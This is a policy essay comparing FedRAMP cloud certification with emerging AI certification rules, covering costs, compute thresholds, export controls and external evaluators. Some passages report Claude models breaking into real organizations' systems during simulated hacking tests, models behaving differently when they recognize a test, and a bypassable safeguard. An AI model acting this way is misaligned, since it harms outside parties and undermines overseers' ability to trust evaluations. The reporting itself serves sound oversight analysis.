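- FedRAMP's own "Ready" label.

A provider would have had to show how its audit covered 13 of the Key Security Indicators, but it would not have needed a FedRAMP assessor. The certificate would have lasted up to a year after an agency first used it.

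FedRAMP kept the idea but narrowed it. Under its *Initial Outcome from RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks* (2026), FedRAMP will at first accept only one outside framework, SOC 2 Type II, and only for the temporary Class A certificate. It may add others depending on demand and its capacity to review them. It also gave providers more time to schedule a full assessment, allowing two years from their initial listing. But it ruled out anything broader: "No reciprocity is intended or will be granted in this process."

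Commenters had questioned the quality of SOC 2 audits. FedRAMP replied that a stricter assessment would follow before an agency used a service for more than low-risk trials. This is sensible because a weak audit does less harm if it leads only to a trial. It also means the accepted audit saves a vendor nothing on the certificate most agencies need.

Class A could still reduce the newcomer's biggest disadvantage, having to pay before it knows whether it will win. Suppose a vendor spends $100,000 on a Class A certificate and a trial, and pays the full $2 million only if the agency then commits to buy. With the other illustrative numbers unchanged, a newcomer with a 30% chance of winning breaks even on a contract worth about $1.38 million a year, down from $2.62 million. An established supplier with a 90% chance needs about $1.32 million, so the two break-even points are almost the same.

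The result depends on the agency waiting for the full assessment after the trial. If it buys a rival's certified product in the meantime, it has only learned from the trial that it wanted that kind of tool.

### Who gains from reuse

Agencies do reuse reviews. The 24 major agencies had 390 authorizations in June 2017, 926 in July 2019 and 1,478 in April 2023. The last total works out to about five per approved service. Growth averaged about 260 a year in the first period and 150 a year in the second. In fiscal year 2025, FedRAMP recorded 350 new reuses. That figure leaves out first authorizations and may cover more agencies, so it isn't strictly comparable, but it suggests that reuse sped up again.

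Each time another agency reuses its certificate, a new vendor spreads a cost it has already paid over more customers. In the break-even model, a vendor with one agency customer must earn about $1.29 million a year from that agency to cover its certificate. With five customers, it needs only about $0.26 million a year from each, so a small company can cover the cost with modest contracts.

But reuse also makes the approved vendor the easy choice. An official who wants a case-management tool this quarter can read an approved product's existing package and sign. Choosing an uncertified rival means waiting for its review and perhaps, under the older process, paying for it. Each further agency that picks the approved product adds to that vendor's revenue and reputation, while the rival gains neither.

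Certified firms of any size have the advantage, as specialists like OPEXUS show. Large firms benefit more often because they entered early and can afford to certify more products. Reuse therefore helps competition if new firms can get certified easily, and otherwise harms it. A vendor with a new 20x certificate offers an agency the same shortcut as an incumbent, if the agency trusts the new kind of evidence.

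Even then, the certificate alone won't bring customers. A cautious official may take a low ATO count on the Marketplace as a warning. EconoTimes reported that Perplexity's listing showed three authorizations within days of its full certification, but few start-ups are as well known.

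## Which AI developers certification schemes would cover

An AI rule can protect large firms only if it burdens their smaller competitors, so it matters which developers the rule covers. As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States requires developers to get a certificate before they release a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The EU will soon require a check before sale for AI systems with certain sensitive uses, including systems made by small companies. Rules for the most capable models apply mainly to large developers and mostly require them to publish or report information.

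Several of these rules use compute thresholds, which are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, about 10²³ operations are enough to train a model with one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). The EU's higher threshold is 100 times that number, and California's and New York's are 1,000 times it.

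| Scheme | Who must comply | Who checks | What triggers a new check | Relief for small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Makers of AI for listed uses, such as recruitment, or for regulated products | Usually the maker, sometimes an outside body | A substantial change that the first check did not cover | Simpler documents and quality systems, priority in test programs |
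| EU general-purpose models | Developers of models above about 10²³ operations | The European Commission's AI Office | A new model, or a change that uses over a third of the original compute | No exemption by size |
| EU models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, unless they can rebut the presumption of risk | The AI Office | A new model, or a new risk in an existing one | No exemption by size |
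| US voluntary framework | Nobody; developers of models with advanced hacking abilities may take part | Federal agencies | A new model that may pass a classified threshold | None stated |
| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Nobody before release | A new or substantially changed model, which needs new public documents | Main duties start above $500 million in yearly revenue |

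### Uses the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act puts heavy duties on makers of AI systems for certain uses, which it calls high-risk. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk whether its maker has ten employees or 100,000. The maker must manage risks, keep technical documents and provide for human oversight, then carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements. For most stand-alone systems, the maker does this itself and signs a declaration. An outside tester, known as a notified body, must assess some biometric systems, as well as AI in products such as lifts if product law already requires outside testing.

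The EU had planned to apply most of these rules from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The Omnibus also extended some relief for small and medium-sized firms to companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover. They can submit simplified technical documents, which notified bodies must accept, and run a quality management system scaled to their size. They also get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. This summary comes from *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026), by ACT, a trade association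 that lobbied for the changes. ACT notes that many of its members hope to outgrow the old limit long before they can afford a large compliance department.

These measures reduce the work for small firms but don't exempt them, and some may arrive late. Member states have until August 2, 2027 to set up national sandboxes, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. A start-up in a country that waits until the deadline might therefore have four months to use one before the rules for stand-alone systems apply. The AI Office may also run a sandbox for the whole EU, but ACT says its entry requirements are still unclear. ACT also warns that there are too few notified bodies for the coming assessments. A shortage would hurt only firms that need an outside assessment, but those firms could not sell their systems until they got one.

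### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers must document their models for authorities and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models that pose systemic risks must also address dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control.

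The AI Office does not approve models before release. So far it has relied mainly on technical talks with companies, and it expects to use its formal powers when voluntary compliance fails, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

A company that adapts someone else's model usually avoids these duties. The Commission generally presumes that a modified model counts as a new one if modifying it used more than a third of the original's training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that firms making small modifications should not have to meet all the obligations.

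This can favor start-ups that build on a large company's model over those that train their own. Suppose one start-up trains a small language model from scratch with 2 × 10²³ operations. That is over the threshold, so it has to comply. A second start-up uses ten times as much compute to adapt a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train. That is less than a third of the original compute, so it generally does not have to comply. The duties at this level are mostly paperwork, so the effect on competition is probably small.

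Established developers also got more time. Models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness, while a newcomer's first model gets no grace period. But developers replace their models so often that the extra time probably helps them little. The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose AI unchanged, and ACT complains that small firms got no relief from them.

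### What compliance might cost

The EU's high-risk rules do not apply yet, so nobody can compare forecasts of their cost with actual spending. A 2021 study for the Commission's impact assessment estimated that the rules would cost €29,277 a year for an AI product that cost €170,000 to develop, or about 17% of that amount. It estimated the staff time each duty would take and put a price on that time.

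Wu and Liu (2023) argued in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* that this was far too low. They were the chief operating officer and chief executive of PerceptIn, a start-up that makes small self-driving vehicles. They reported that compliance cost the company $344,000 per deployment on average, 2.3 times what it spent on research and development.

They gave three examples:

- In China, where no testing standards existed, the company spent $25,000 a month on a site for tests and demonstrations.
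- A European city asked for a plan covering 40 risk scenarios. PerceptIn had budgeted 20 working days and $10,000, but the work took 400 days and $200,000.
- In Japan, it spent $500,000 over two years, partly on marketing to win officials' confidence.

These are real costs, but they come from one company's account of vehicle permits, before the AI Act existed. Counting the Japanese marketing as compliance is also a stretch. Without the Japanese example, the remaining two average $250,000, still well above the company's research spending.

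Wu and Liu blamed the lack of a common standard, because each answer to the European city led to more questions. They wanted a single global standard and an agency modeled on the FDA. Their evidence is therefore a better argument against unclear or inconsistent rules than against certification.

They also simulated what happens when fixed compliance costs triple from $200,000 to $600,000 a year. The operating margin of a start-up with $2 million in revenue falls from 13% to -7%, while that of a "tech giant" with $20 million in revenue falls from 22% to 20%. A real technology giant has thousands of times that revenue, so the increase would barely affect its margin. The simulation assumes that compliance costs don't rise with revenue, so it shows how large the effect could be but does not test whether it occurs.

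ACT cites Commission impact assessments that estimate compliance costs of hundreds of thousands of euros for one high-risk product. This could be consistent with the 2021 figure of €29,277 a year, which adds up to more than €100,000 in four years, and the larger estimate may also include one-time work such as setting up a quality management system. None of these forecasts has been checked against the actual costs of a company selling a high-risk system under the Act.

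### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Developers above both its compute and revenue thresholds must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and then follow it. Developers above only the compute threshold, such as a well-funded new laboratory that has trained a very large model but has little revenue, must still publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports.

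Neither law requires an outside audit or permission to release a model. A start-up that builds applications on Claude or ChatGPT has no duties under either, and most companies that train their own models are far below the compute threshold. The direct cost therefore falls mostly on the large developers, which critics expect certification to protect.

### Voluntary federal tests

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary process for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose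 those partners. Section 3(c) rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license or preclearance for AI models.

The draft order had allowed 90 days of access. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. One concern was that a voluntary review could turn into licensing.

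The government was already testing models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its predecessor have had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined by May 2026, when CAISI reported more than 40 completed assessments. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June the White House pressed Meta to sign as well. All of these companies are very large or heavily funded.

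The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not released the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Even though the program is voluntary, this secrecy puts new developers at a disadvantage, because they cannot look up what officials expect, while companies already working with the government can learn it from them.

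In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Trump called it "morally binding", but officials announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### Export controls as a license

Ten days after the June executive order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a license before any foreign person could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter led Anthropic to shut down both models.

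Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government believed users could bypass a safeguard meant to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision to a House committee in July, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns beforehand. He said that, unlike a license application, a letter of this kind does not need review by several departments.

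On June 26 the government exempted certain trusted partners that wanted Mythos 5 from its export controls, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lutnick said his department had reassessed the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Anthropic replied that the bypass exposed only "minor" flaws that other public models could also find. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it. If so, the voluntary test did not protect Anthropic from a ban three days after launch. A developer with a formal license could at least have cited it in its defense.

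The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the letter changed how other companies behaved. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model broadly only after the administration gave the "green light", as Axios put it on July 8. The center, a left-leaning think tank, worries that a president could favor or punish companies in secret. But it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

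The government's account fits a single emergency measure better than a licensing system, since Commerce withdrew the controls and did not extend them to every developer. But S&P Global reported that Kessler also told Congress his bureau has "tools at our disposal" against developers that skip the order's voluntary process, and that companies now know this. That supports the center's reading, because the process is not really voluntary for a developer that expects a ban if it refuses.

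The legal basis is uncertain. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had long held that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and a pending bill would give it power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the letter. Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025) supports government approval of model releases but concludes that Congress would first have to authorize it.

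Small firms that had built products on the two models lost access to those models overnight, even though small firms were not the target. Early access for selected partners may also put small firms at a disadvantage. If the government helps choose who gets a powerful security tool first, a cybersecurity start-up outside that group has to compete without it.

### How purchasing terms create requirements

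The federal government can also make a voluntary test compulsory for its suppliers. Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, describes several ways to do this. For example, Congress can write the requirement into purchasing law, as it did when it directed agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors then found it cheaper to make all their products accessible than to maintain separate versions.

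A president can also issue an order that agencies turn into contract terms. After an order against "woke AI", the Energy Department made compliance with the resulting principles material to winning contracts and getting paid. The department's clause also binds subcontractors at every level.

A contracting officer can go further without any new rule by making the government's AI test a minimum condition for one contract or by giving tested models a better rating. Tillipman thinks a better rating is often more powerful at first, because vendors change their behavior before anyone announces a requirement. Officers have good reason to prefer tested models, since few agencies can judge a model's hacking abilities themselves. GSA already gives popular AI assistants priority in FedRAMP, and in March it signed an agreement for CAISI to support evaluations on the platform where agencies try out AI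 tools.

The terms can apply to companies that never sell to the government. A main contractor that falsely certifies compliance can face a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, so it will demand the same commitments from its suppliers. For example, if an agency requires tested models and buys case-management software that contains a model, the software vendor must ask the model's developer for proof of testing.

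Tillipman's precedents include FedRAMP, which began as OMB guidance and later became law. They show that agencies can turn guidance into a requirement, but they come from other rules, so it is still a prediction that agencies will do the same with frontier tests.

If they do, a start-up that sells applications could comply by choosing a tested model, most likely from one of the companies with testing agreements. A small developer with its own model would be worse off. Even if its model were far too weak to cause concern, it would struggle to prove that to a buyer without a published standard. Tillipman proposes a public testing method and accredited private assessors, with only the details of threats kept secret. This would give small developers a standard to meet, but they would probably also have to pay an assessor.

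### Bills and an industry regulator

Congress has considered rules that would cover even fewer developers. A bipartisan House draft from June would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). It would also override state AI laws, so the thresholds in California and New York may not last. But Duball described Congress as at an impasse in late September, with Trump opposed to legislation.

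The other main proposal is an industry regulator modeled on FINRA, like the one OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier 2026), written for the Cato Institute, describes how it might work. Accredited private evaluators would test frontier models before release, monitor them afterwards and audit how developers manage risk. The regulator could order fixes or recommend that a model lose its certificate. A federal agency would review the most important standards and make the final decision on blocking a release.

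Frazier objects to putting all of this in one private body. Brokers can hardly work outside FINRA, so expelling a firm can end its business. If federal law required AI developers to join a similar body, that body could decide who was allowed to compete. Courts have generally insisted that public officials keep control of such powers. A federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track process to expel a member before the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, had reviewed the case. More government supervision would make the arrangement fairer but also bring back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

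Frazier would instead charter several smaller bodies, each specializing in a risk such as cyberattacks or biological weapons and reporting to the agency with expertise in that field. CAISI would set the capability thresholds and minimum level of testing for all of them. A developer of a model with a single use could then skip irrelevant tests, and evaluators would compete to develop better methods. Frazier admits that developers might shop for the most lenient body. The plan would also work less well for a small company with a general-purpose model. If its model crossed the thresholds for both cyberattacks and biology, the company could have to give evidence to two regulators, which would burden it more than a larger rival.

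## Where the cloud record applies to AI and where it does not

Whether AI certification would burden newcomers as FedRAMP did depends on how the AI and cloud markets differ. The table lists the main differences and how each would probably change the outcome for small developers.

| Feature | FedRAMP | AI certification | Small developers, compared with small cloud vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One buyer | Every customer, if it is a license | Worse off |
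| Scope | Any service that wants federal customers | Often only models above a compute threshold | Better off while the threshold keeps pace |
| Standards | A long-established catalog of controls | Few agreed tests | Worse off |
| Change | Months to approve a significant change | New models every few months | Worse off if each model needs a review |
| Assessors | Private firms for hire | A few evaluators, working mostly with the largest developers | Worse off |
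| Dependence | Reviewers judged products already in use | Reviewers could act before release | Better off, since refusing a leader is easier |

### One buyer or the whole market

Suppose a cloud company earns $10 million a year from businesses and could earn another $1 million from agencies. Under the break-even model's illustrative numbers, a certificate costs $4.5 million over five years and brings in $3.5 million of gross profit, so the company skips it and keeps selling only to businesses.

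If every sale required the certificate, the company would pay for it, because $4.5 million would protect $38.5 million of gross profit. A license would therefore deter fewer companies of this size than FedRAMP does. But a start-up with $1 million in total yearly sales could not recover the cost and would have no other market. It would also earn nothing while it waited for approval, whereas a cloud start-up can sell to businesses during that time.

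### An assessment next to the cost of training

Few companies could afford to train a leading model even if no certificate were required. The research group Epoch AI found that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates up to July 2026, in which the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027.

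The final training run is only part of the expense. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments and other research. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The estimated shares have wide margins of error.

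Suppose an AI certificate requires a $3 million assessment, near the top of the range that cloud providers reported to GAO. That fee is 0.3% of a $1 billion budget, so it would hardly matter to the leading AI firms, but it is 30% of a $10 million budget.

A compute threshold changes who has to pay. Denain and Wu estimate the cost of a training run by dividing its number of operations by the number a chip completes in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly rent. The chip they use performs at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If training achieves a quarter of that speed and the chip rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $225 million and 10²⁵ cost about $22 million. Across their ranges for speed and rent, 10²⁶ operations cost about $120 million to $560 million, and 10²⁵ cost a tenth of that.

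| Developer | Yearly research computing | $3 million as a share | Spent on final runs | Could a model pass 10²⁵ (EU)? | Could a model pass 10²⁶ (California, New York)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 0.06% | About $480 million | Yes | Possibly |
| Illustrative large developer | $1 billion | 0.3% | $100 million, at a tenth | Yes | Probably not |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 1.4% | About $27 million | Possibly | No |
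| MiniMax | $141 million | 2.1% | About $32 million | Possibly | No |
| Illustrative small developer | $10 million | 30% | At most $10 million | No | No |

The developer that would spend 30% of its budget on the assessment is outside both thresholds, and most of those inside would pay 2% or less. The exception is a follower that needs few experiments of its own because it can learn from published work or train on a leader's output, as Anthropic accuses MiniMax of doing with more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. A follower that spent $12 million of a $15 million budget on one efficient run could just pass 10²⁵ operations, and the assessment would then cost 20% of its budget.

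A license would be harder on open-weight developers, which let anyone download and run their models. They often earn nothing from downloads, so they may have no sales to cover the fee. Companies that adapt other developers' models would avoid the fee only if the rule, like the EU's, exempted small modifications. If each adapted model needed its own assessment, a company that spent $50,000 adapting a model would pay 60 times as much for permission to release it.

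A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with scenarios for 2030 ranging from 61 to 528. As computing gets cheaper, developers with smaller budgets will be able to reach the threshold. If the price fell by 30% a year, the $225 million run would cost about $77 million after three years. Raising the threshold would exempt those developers but leave more capable models unchecked.

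### Testing behavior instead of controls

FedRAMP's assessors work from a catalog of what to look for. Even in the long dispute over GCC High, both sides knew that federal rules required encryption in transit. AI evaluators often have less agreement about what to require. Fairness, for example, has several mathematical definitions, and Guha and colleagues point out that a system cannot always satisfy them all at once. A regulator would have to pick one, and developers that had built for another would have to rework their models.

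The tests themselves can also go wrong. Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic blamed test environments that outside parties had misconfigured. The rate was low, but a certification program would still need evaluators that can contain a model skilled at hacking, which limits how many firms could do the work.

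Unlike a cloud server, an AI model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one of three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. The second is that a model can do serious harm inside the company long before release. The third is that many risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo, which evaluates models for dangerous behavior, argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to gain from rules that require deeper access for evaluators, but the timing of that incident supports its argument.

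Unsettled tests hurt small developers in two ways. First-time applicants have to guess what will satisfy the evaluator, as applicants in the first 20x pilot did. A certificate also helps an unknown company less, because buyers have little reason to trust a test that a dangerous model could pass.

### Reviews slower than releases

In 2023 the Business Software Alliance complained that FedRAMP took 4 to 12 months to approve a significant change to an authorized service. AI developers replace whole models in less time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and published its own evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 between the two. A model could be close to obsolete when it went on sale after a four-month review, and almost certainly would be after a 12-month review.

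An established developer could keep selling its last certified model while it waited, but a newcomer would have nothing to sell. Fees for three models a year, at $3 million each, would equal 0.9% of a $1 billion budget, 6.4% of what MiniMax spent on research computing, and 90% of a $10 million budget.

Slow approval can also make products less safe. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who said that "critical fixes" to military software were "sitting on the shelf" awaiting approval. An AI developer that found its model helping criminals hack hospitals would face the same problem if the corrected version needed a new certificate. A rule could let developers release corrections immediately, but retraining a model to fix one behavior can change others, so someone would still have to check the model afterwards.

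Frazier suggests fixed deadlines for the government's decisions and provisional certificates for models with minor faults, which the developer would have to fix within a set time. Another option is to certify a developer's safety practices and test individual models less often, which fits Apollo's point about company procedures. That would suit frequent model releases, but a developer with ten models could spread the cost of the certificate across them, giving it an advantage over a developer with one.

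### Few evaluators, working on developers' terms

The organizations that examine frontier models have so far worked mostly with the largest developers. METR has assessed risks with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. By mid-October 2026 Anthropic had also begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic also uses the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also named METR, along with Apollo, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

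These assessments take a lot of work. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working for more than eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 27 weeks of one person's work on a single question, more than twice what FedRAMP's staff had spent on GCC High by late 2023. If ten teams could each complete four assessments a year, the total of 40 would not be enough for the almost 70 new models a year above 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI's main projection implies between 2027 and 2030.

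Someone would then have to decide which developers are evaluated first. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026 and took no payment from Anthropic for the study beyond free use of its models. An evaluator that relies on donations has good reason to start with the most capable models, since they are probably the most dangerous. But a small developer that needed a certificate to sell would have to wait at the back of the queue or pay an evaluator that had time for it.

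Evaluators that take no fee avoid the conflict of interest that FedRAMP's assessors have, but they still depend on the developer for access, and the terms of access vary by agreement.

| Evaluator | Team and access | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access like an employee's | Anthropic can redact non-public information but cannot veto the report |
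| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with access to selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can ask for confidential information to come out, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a few models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

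OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, although Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

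Redactions limit how far others can rely on the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That may be true, but reuse under FedRAMP depends on agencies being able to read the evidence and judge it. Without it, a customer has to trust the evaluator's conclusion, and a smaller developer cannot see what a successful assessment looks like.

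These agreements improve on FedRAMP in one respect. Apollo and Transluce can explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will list the requests that OpenAI declined. GCC High's assessors reportedly shared their doubts only in private.

### Refusing a model that people already use

FedRAMP approved GCC High partly because agencies already relied on it. A regulator that checked AI models before release could refuse one more easily, because customers could keep using the old model. The government imposed controls on Fable 5 in June 2026, when few customers could have depended on it, and withdrew them within weeks, so the episode does not show whether officials could have resisted customer pressure for a year.

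Customers can probably switch between AI models more easily than between clouds. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites a June research note in which the bank UBS found that 60% of surveyed companies were limiting their AI spending and that work was moving to open and Chinese models. Companies that move work to save money can presumably also move it when a regulator bans a model, at least for routine tasks.

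The regulator would lose this advantage if a serious fault came to light a year after release. By then thousands of products might run on the model, many of them from small firms with no spare engineers to rebuild and retest them. The regulator would have to choose between disrupting customers and accepting a known risk, as FedRAMP did with GCC High. It could not recall an open-weight model. Frazier would let Congress decide in advance whether a model can stay in use with temporary safeguards during an appeal. This would give officials a middle option, though a developer could use the appeal to gain time while more customers came to depend on its model.

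### Does the comparison mislead?

A supporter of AI certification could reject the comparison with FedRAMP. FedRAMP applied the same controls to a 40-person software company and to Amazon, while most proposals for frontier AI cover only developers that spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. If a threshold exempts small firms, their trouble with FedRAMP is irrelevant. The cost figures above largely support this argument, since most companies that a $3 million fee would ruin fall below the thresholds.

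But the cloud record has better evidence of newcomers' long waits and trouble finding sponsors than of what they paid. Those problems arose because too few people could do the reviews, and those people could choose whom to help. AI evaluation has an even worse shortage of such people, and a threshold does nothing to ease it for companies above the threshold.

A new developer that has raised $500 million to challenge the leaders could easily pay the fee. But it would still need time from evaluators that have never worked with it, and it would have to pass tests that are still unsettled while its rivals sold models that had already passed. Companies like this are the most likely to take customers from the leaders, so delaying them could entrench the leaders more than a fee that drives out many small firms.

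Small developers are not entirely safe either, because a threshold in a law does not limit what buyers can require. If agencies and their main contractors ask every supplier for proof of testing, as Tillipman expects some to do, a developer with a $10 million budget could face the 30% cost after all.
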